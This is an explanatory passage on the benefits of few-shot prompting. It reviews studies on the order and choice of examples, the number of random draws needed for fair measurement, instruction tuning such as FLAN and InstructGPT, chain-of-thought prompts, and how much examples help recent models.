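Recency bias implies that the same examples in a different order can give a different score. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the 2.7-billion-parameter model with two film reviews, it scored 88.5% on SST-2 with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive one first. Across ten sets of four examples, in every possible order, its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%.

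Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied example order on eleven classification datasets with four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. Prompts usually had four examples. They tried all 24 possible orders of each of five random sets, or 120 runs per dataset. For the 175-billion model, which cost more to run, they tried 12 orders of two sets. Each run used 256 test items.

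The spread between runs was much smaller for the largest model on most tasks, but not on all:

| Dataset | 2.7 billion: average | Standard deviation | 175 billion: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 78.0 | 10.7 | 93.9 | 0.6 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 76.8 | 11.7 | 91.0 | 1.0 |
| AG News | 72.9 | 4.8 | 85.1 | 1.7 |
| RTE | 48.6 | 1.9 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| CommitmentBank | 50.4 | 0.7 | 75.1 | 5.1 |
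| Subj (subjective or objective) | 49.1 | 2.9 | 71.2 | 7.3 |

The smaller model's low spread in the last three rows is not an advantage, because the model was close to guessing on RTE and Subj, and on CommitmentBank it scored lower than it would have by always giving the most common label.

Choosing the four best orders after seeing the scores raised the largest model's average over the eleven datasets by 3.6 points, and its score on Subj by 9.9. Doing this in practice requires labelled data to test on. How well an order works on one model also doesn't predict how well it works on another. The rankings of the 24 orders on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter models had a correlation of just 0.05. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest.

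When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-2 more examples, its average score rose, but its scores still varied widely with the order of the examples. Calibration also raised the average in their tests without removing this wide variation.

Most of the bad example orders made the model give nearly every item the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find good orders without labelled data. They had the model write new inputs in the style of the examples, ran every order on these inputs, and kept the four orders whose predicted labels were most evenly spread. This improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average across all the models. For the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy by about 5 points on Subj and CommitmentBank but lowered it by about 1 point on MPQA and SST-5.

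### Which examples go into the prompt

The score also depends on which examples are in the prompt. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran GPT-3 on SST-2 with five random sets of examples and got 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%. Someone who tried only the last set would have thought GPT-3 was 7 to 9 points worse at the task than someone who tried any of the others.

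They then chose examples that resembled each test item. A separate model, RoBERTa, turned every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and the program put the nearest labelled examples into the prompt. In a trial on 100 Natural Questions items, GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten nearest examples and 31% with the ten farthest. The full results compare random examples with the nearest ones:

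| Dataset | Examples | Random | Nearest, plain RoBERTa | Nearest, RoBERTa trained to compare sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| WebQuestions | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

Similar examples did better in every case but one, TriviaQA with plain RoBERTa. Part of the gain on factual questions comes from examples that contain the answer. For a test question about which garden was the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the nearest example was almost the same question, with the Persian style as its answer. The method also needs a large labelled collection to search. GPT-3's score rose as Liu and colleagues searched more of the 79,000 training questions in Natural Questions, so these results are not a fair guide for someone with only 64 labelled examples.

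The order of the examples mattered little in this setting. Liu and colleagues tried the same 64 examples in five orders, and GPT-3 scored between 41.6% and 42.8% on Natural Questions. The task has no fixed set of labels for the model to favour, and the examples were all relevant, which may be why this result differs from that of Lu and colleagues.

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of changing the examples with the effect of reordering them. It used newer models, namely GPT-5-nano and fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Each of ten sets of examples was tested in ten orders, with 500 items per combination. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.3 points when the examples changed and 2.0 when only their order changed. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order (2.3) than to the choice of examples (2.0). The best order found on one mathematics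 dataset did no better than a random order on another.

### How many draws a fair measurement needs

These effects make a curve over K from a single random draw hard to trust. Every point on it holds different examples in a different order, so a dip or a peak may be luck. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, provide a recent case. They measured macro F1 on AG News with five models:

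| Model | K = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Two of the Llama models scored highest with no examples. Adding examples lowered their scores by far more than the noise from having only 200 test articles. But Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of examples, always sorted by label, and their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test articles. They suggest that Llama 4 Scout's score rises and falls as examples are added because of the model's internal design, and that a few examples disrupt Llama 3.3's otherwise good predictions. An unlucky set of examples could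 also explain either result, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

They also had to fix their scoring. Llama 3.3 often answered in a sentence, and their first program could not find the label in it, so the score with five examples was 25.6 instead of 78.5. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, which may still have cut off some answers.

The number of draws that a fair comparison needs follows from the spread. If scores vary between draws with a standard deviation s, the average of n draws has a standard error of s/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For a true difference d to be twice its standard error:

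n = 8s² / d²

This gives the number of draws at each value of K:

| Spread between draws (s) | Example | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | GPT-3, SST-2, eight examples | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 points | Typical model in *Order Matters* | 3 | 18 | 72 |
| 5 points | GPT-3, CommitmentBank, four examples | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 points | GPT-3, AG News, four examples, unbalanced labels | 32 | 200 | 800 |

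The 3-point row combines the spreads from choice and order, assuming they are independent (√(2.3² + 2.0²) ≈ 3.0). For a typical classification task, about 20 draws at each K, each in a fresh random order, are enough to detect a difference of 2 points, and ten are enough for a difference of 3. Five draws, as in Zhao et al. and Liu et al., can detect a gain of 20 points but can't trace a curve that rises by one point each time K doubles. More draws do not make up for a small test set, so the test items should be the same at every K.

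For most of their scores, Brown and colleagues drew a new set of examples for every test question. Averaging over these sets makes their curves more reliable than results from a single set, but it also hides how much scores vary from one set to another. A user who writes one prompt and keeps it could therefore do much better or much worse than the published figure.

### Correct examples that still do harm

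Min and colleagues found that examples with random labels could still help. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which correctly labeled examples do harm. It tested 15 chat models on film reviews with 32 examples, averaging over 100 random draws. The researchers reversed the meaning of some examples, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise for the film, and changed the labels to match.

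These are the accuracies for seven of the models. "Edited reviews" are test reviews with the same kind of edit.

| Model | Ordinary reviews: no examples | Ordinary examples | Edited examples | Edited reviews: no examples | Ordinary examples | Edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
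| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

Edited examples lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 96.4% with no examples to 56.9%. With neutral facts in their place, such as that the sun rises in the east, accuracy fell only to 85.6%, so the edits caused most of the drop. The largest models' accuracy hardly changed.

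The other half of the table is more worrying for prompt writers because ordinary, unedited examples caused the harm. On edited reviews, 11 of the 15 models did worse with ordinary examples than with none, and Llama 2 7B fell from 93.6% to 48.0%. The exceptions were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and two Qwen 2.5 models. The ordinary examples probably encouraged the models to judge by words of praise or blame, which gives the wrong answer when a word like "can't" reverses the meaning.

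On hard logic puzzles, adding eight ordinary examples to the prompt lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B from 73.3% to 71.5% and that of Gemma 4 31B from 87.3% to 85.9%. Both drops are small, and the scores come from only five runs. Most models scored higher with the examples on the same puzzles, one by 18 points.

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, found that too many examples in a prompt can also lower the score. They had seven instruction-tuned models sort software requirements into functional ones (what a program must do) and non-functional ones (such as how fast or secure it must be). They gave each model up to 160 examples, choosing those that shared the most distinctive words with the requirement being sorted. The score was weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes and gives common classes more weight.

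On PURE, the larger of the two datasets, scores for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3's score levelled off without falling, and Mistral 7B's kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, got worse from the start. When the task had 12 classes instead of two, scores for the Llama and Gemma models fell steeply with long prompts. Scores for the two GPT models did not fall significantly, and DeepSeek-V3's rose between 120 and 160 examples.

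For most of these models, Tang and colleagues report only a fall from the peak score, which is milder than a fall below the zero-shot score. The way they chose examples may also explain some of the decline. The program added the most similar examples first, so later ones were less relevant to the item and left the good examples as a smaller share of the prompt.

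## How instruction training reduces the need for examples

GPT-3 learned only from ordinary web text, in which an instruction is poor evidence of what comes next. In 2021, developers began to train base models further on requests paired with good responses. After that training, a request in the prompt is strong evidence that a response should follow, so an example adds less information.

The Bayesian film-review case illustrates how much difference instruction training could make. Suppose it raises the starting probability of judging the sentiment from 30% to 95%, leaving 2% for continuing the text and 3% for naming the topic. The other invented numbers stay the same, including the model's 90% accuracy when it judges the sentiment.

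| Model and prompt | Starting probability of judging sentiment | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, one example | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no instruction | 1% | 0.9 | 56.6 | 55.7 |
| Base model, instruction | 30% | 27.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model, same instruction | 95% | 85.5 | 89.7 | 4.2 |

The last gain is small because the model was already doing the right task. It still misjudges 10% of reviews, and examples reduce those errors only if they teach the model something beyond what the task is, such as where a particular dataset draws the line between two labels.

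### FLAN

Jason Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tested the idea in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They started with LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, and 62 existing datasets. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that put the task into words, such as a question asking whether a film review is positive or negative. They trained the model on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

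A fair test needed tasks that FLAN had not practised. The team therefore sorted the datasets into twelve types and, before testing one type, trained a separate version of FLAN without any dataset of that type. These are some of the scores, with FLAN's averaged over its templates:

| Dataset | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | FLAN zero-shot | FLAN few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
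| ARC Challenge | 51.4 | 51.5 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 42.8 |
| SST-2 | 71.6 | 95.6 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| CommitmentBank (accuracy) | 46.4 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 82.6 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 29.9 | 18.6 | 27.2 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 77.7 | 67.3 | 72.3 |

Zero-shot FLAN, using the template that did best on development data, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on only 10. So instruction training replaced the examples on some tasks, but on others, such as Natural Questions, it produced only a small part of the improvement that examples gave GPT-3.

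FLAN and GPT-3 also differed in size and training text, so the better comparison is between FLAN and its base model, LaMDA-PT. On SST-2, LaMDA-PT scored 51.0 with no examples and 92.3 with five, and FLAN scored 92.6 with none. On French to English, the three scores were 7.2, 34.7 and 35.5. On one version of TriviaQA, they were 18.4, 55.1 (with ten examples) and 55.0. On these tasks, instruction training raised scores about as much as putting five or ten examples in the prompt. LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores are probably too low, though, because the FLAN team gave it the prompts that Brown and colleagues had tuned for GPT-3.

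Two further results support the explanation that FLAN had learned to use instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same datasets without the instructions, the model did much worse on unfamiliar types of task. FLAN also gained little on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where a base model needs no instruction. It beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such tasks, and it scored below GPT-3 on Winogrande, which is one of them. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, instruction training lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks.

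Results from a smaller model give some reason to doubt that instruction training makes models follow the meaning of their instructions closely. Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, tested T0, a 3-billion-parameter model with similar training, on eight datasets with 95 prompts, many of them borrowed from other tasks. On seven of the eight datasets, the best prompts were borrowed. On RTE, prompts written for a mathematics dataset had a median accuracy of 73.3%, against 61.4% for RTE's own prompts. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt did help. Prompts that did so had a median rank of 33 out of 95, against 52 for the others. Without such a list, the labels in a few examples would supply the same information.

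### InstructGPT

FLAN's training tasks came from researchers' datasets. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead trained GPT-3 itself on requests that OpenAI's customers had typed. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to some of these requests, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on those responses. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce responses that the second scored highly. OpenAI named the result InstructGPT.

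Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's output to that of GPT-3 without examples 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, this fell to 71% (±4 points), so examples closed a good part of the gap, but far from all of it. Contractors also preferred the output of an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to that of the full-size GPT-3 without examples.

That few-shot prompt differed from those Brown and colleagues used because the same text preceded every request, whatever its subject. Two members of the team spent an hour each looking for a suitable text, and they kept the one that earned the highest score from the ranking model. This text could encourage GPT-3 to follow instructions, but it held no examples of the particular task. The 71% figure therefore doesn't show how InstructGPT would compare with GPT-3 given 32 examples of the task.

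Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's datasets. Contractors rated this model's answers about as highly as those of GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and clearly below InstructGPT's. The researchers attribute this to the mix of customer requests, of which only about 18% were classification or question answering and about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming. Early versions of InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation, but mixing some ordinary next-token training back in removed much of the gap.

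### Asking for the steps

An instruction can also change how a model works out its answer. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question. The model wrote out its reasoning, and a second prompt then asked it for the final answer. They tried this on 12 reasoning datasets, six of them arithmetic, mostly with text-davinci-002, so the results describe an instruction-tuned descendant of GPT-3 and not the original. These are the accuracies on two of the arithmetic sets, both made up of word problems:

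| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples showing only the answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt improved accuracy far more than eight ordinary examples did. Examples with worked solutions still did best, but the sentence produced most of the same gain. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

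Kojima and colleagues also show that a zero-shot score can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the plain zero-shot prompt scored 12.7% or 54.3%, depending on how it asked for the final answer. A badly worded zero-shot prompt makes examples look more useful than they are, as it did for the original GPT-3 on translation.

### Arithmetic on recent models

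Instruction-tuned models now usually write out their steps without being asked, and developers have trained reasoning models to do so at length before they answer, so examples add less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing worked examples on GSM8K and the harder MATH set, using open, instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

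Cheng and colleagues found a fault in common scoring programs, which took the last number in the output as the answer even though the zero-shot prompt asked models to put the answer in a box. With this fault, examples seemed to help. After they corrected it, zero-shot prompting matched or beat eight worked examples in most cases, whichever of seven methods chose the examples. In the few cases where examples did better, the gain was small, around 0.2 points for one method. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually did little damage, which suggests that the models made little use of the examples' content.

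Older and weaker models (Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B), however, did significantly better with worked examples, even with the scoring corrected. The earlier findings that examples help were therefore probably right about the models of their time.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison on GSM8K, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each score is an average over ten random draws of examples. The last two columns below give the best score for any K from 1 to 16, which slightly favours prompting with examples.

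| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Examples from the dataset | Examples the model wrote itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B (trained for mathematics) | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Using the dataset's short, human-written solutions as examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Nearly all of that loss disappeared when the examples were the model's own correct solutions, so the harm probably came from imitating an unfamiliar style. Llama, which scored lowest of the three when given only the question, gained 13 points from the dataset's examples and 14 from the one added sentence. (The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with examples from the dataset as 83.4, but its table gives 87.6.)

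Examples that show only answers can do more harm, because they can lead the model to skip its reasoning. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, tested a range of models with zero-shot prompts and with three answer-only examples. Scores in mathematics and science were notably lower with the examples, but most models did better with them on question answering and summarising, where the form of the answer matters more.

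### Classification on recent models

Arithmetic suits zero-shot prompting unusually well, since everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, measured macro F1 on five classification datasets with no examples and with four. They used a large OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-5 in some places and GPT-5.2 in others, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each model either gave its answer at once or reasoned first. The table shows the gain from the four examples, in points:

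| Dataset | GPT-5, answer at once | GPT-5, reasoning first | Qwen3-8B, answer at once | Qwen3-8B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.8 | 1.1 | −3.5 | 10.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| SemEval-2018 (irony) | 0.8 | 3.2 | 16.6 | 12.1 |
| iSarcasmEval (sarcasm) | 1.0 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| **Average** | **0.8** | **1.9** | **6.4** | **7.1** |

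Examples improved GPT-5's scores only slightly. Its zero-shot scores on AG News and TREC varied by half a point or more between repeated runs, so a single gain of under a point is weak evidence, but all ten changes were positive. With four examples, the original GPT-3 from 2020 gained 22 points of accuracy on SST-2 and 17 on AG News in tests by Tony Zhao and colleagues. GPT-5 gained 1.5 and 0.8 points on the same tasks. Anyone who used GPT-3's figures to decide how much data to label for a present-day model would overestimate the benefit many times over.

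Qwen3-8B is much newer than GPT-3 and still gained a lot from examples, so a model's strength matters as well as its instruction training. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) supports this on a different task, predicting whether a traveller will drive, walk or take some other form of transport. It compared each model's zero-shot score with its best score with one to ten examples. Most models improved, but some of the strongest reasoning models did not, even though using the best of ten scores biases the comparison towards prompts with examples.

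### Where examples still help

The remaining gains are largest when the request leaves something out that the writer could not easily have put in.

A short instruction does not convey how narrowly CommitmentBank defines *neutral*. FLAN's accuracy on this dataset, averaged over instruction templates, rose from 64.1% without examples to 82.6% with seven. The standard deviation between templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4, so the wording of the instruction mattered much less. The test has only 56 questions, so the 18-point gain amounts to about ten more correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists specialised labelling schemes among the cases where zero-shot prompting fails.

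When a task has many similar classes, a list of their names does little to show where one ends and the next begins. When Wu and colleagues had small instruction-tuned models sort illicit advertisements into thirteen classes, accuracy was still rising at 128 examples. A handful of examples may not help. On TREC, four examples lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points when it answered immediately, which may be because TREC has six classes and at least two of them had no example.

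Examples helped FLAN on tasks with their own answer formats. On Natural Questions, where the answers are oddly formatted, examples raised its score from 18.6 to 27.2. On WebNLG, which asks for sentences that express a set of database facts, they raised its ROUGE-1 score, a measure of word overlap with the reference texts, from 50.6 to 68.5.

When a format is easy to describe, though, a written description can replace many examples. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, and in one test Pushkin and colleagues counted an answer only in that form. With examples alone, Qwen 2.5 scored 3.0 with one, 52.8 with four and 81.1 with sixteen. With one example and a written instruction about the format, it scored 83.3. The model could already do the arithmetic, since it scored 86.9 with one example and no format instruction when a second prompt extracted the answer whatever its form.

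The rules for recognising irony in a tweet are hard to put into words. Guo and colleagues measured GPT-5's largest gains on irony and sarcasm, about 3 points each when it reasoned first. On irony, Qwen3-8B scored 44.0 with neither examples nor reasoning, 60.7 with four examples, 66.1 with reasoning and 78.2 with both. The examples still helped when the model reasoned, so they probably supplied something about the labels that it could not work out from the request.

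### What developers advise

Developers' guidance has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* recommends different prompts for its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, and its GPT models. Its advice for reasoning models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed". An OpenAI help page recommends the same order for prompting in general, with fine-tuning as the last resort. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, which recommends the newer GPT-5.5 as a default, still warns that the two kinds of model may need different prompts.

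Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends examples more strongly, though less than it used to. Its older page *Multishot prompting* told users that "More examples = better performance". Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* now says that examples "aren't always necessary" and recommends them for particular formats and for requirements that are hard to describe. Its *Prompting best practices* presents them mainly as a way to control format, tone and structure, and another version of that guidance suggests three to five examples.

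Anthropic also advises users to vary their examples so that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns, and notes that Claude 4 models follow the details of examples very closely. This makes careless examples riskier. Correct but unrepresentative examples have lowered the scores of several recent chat models.
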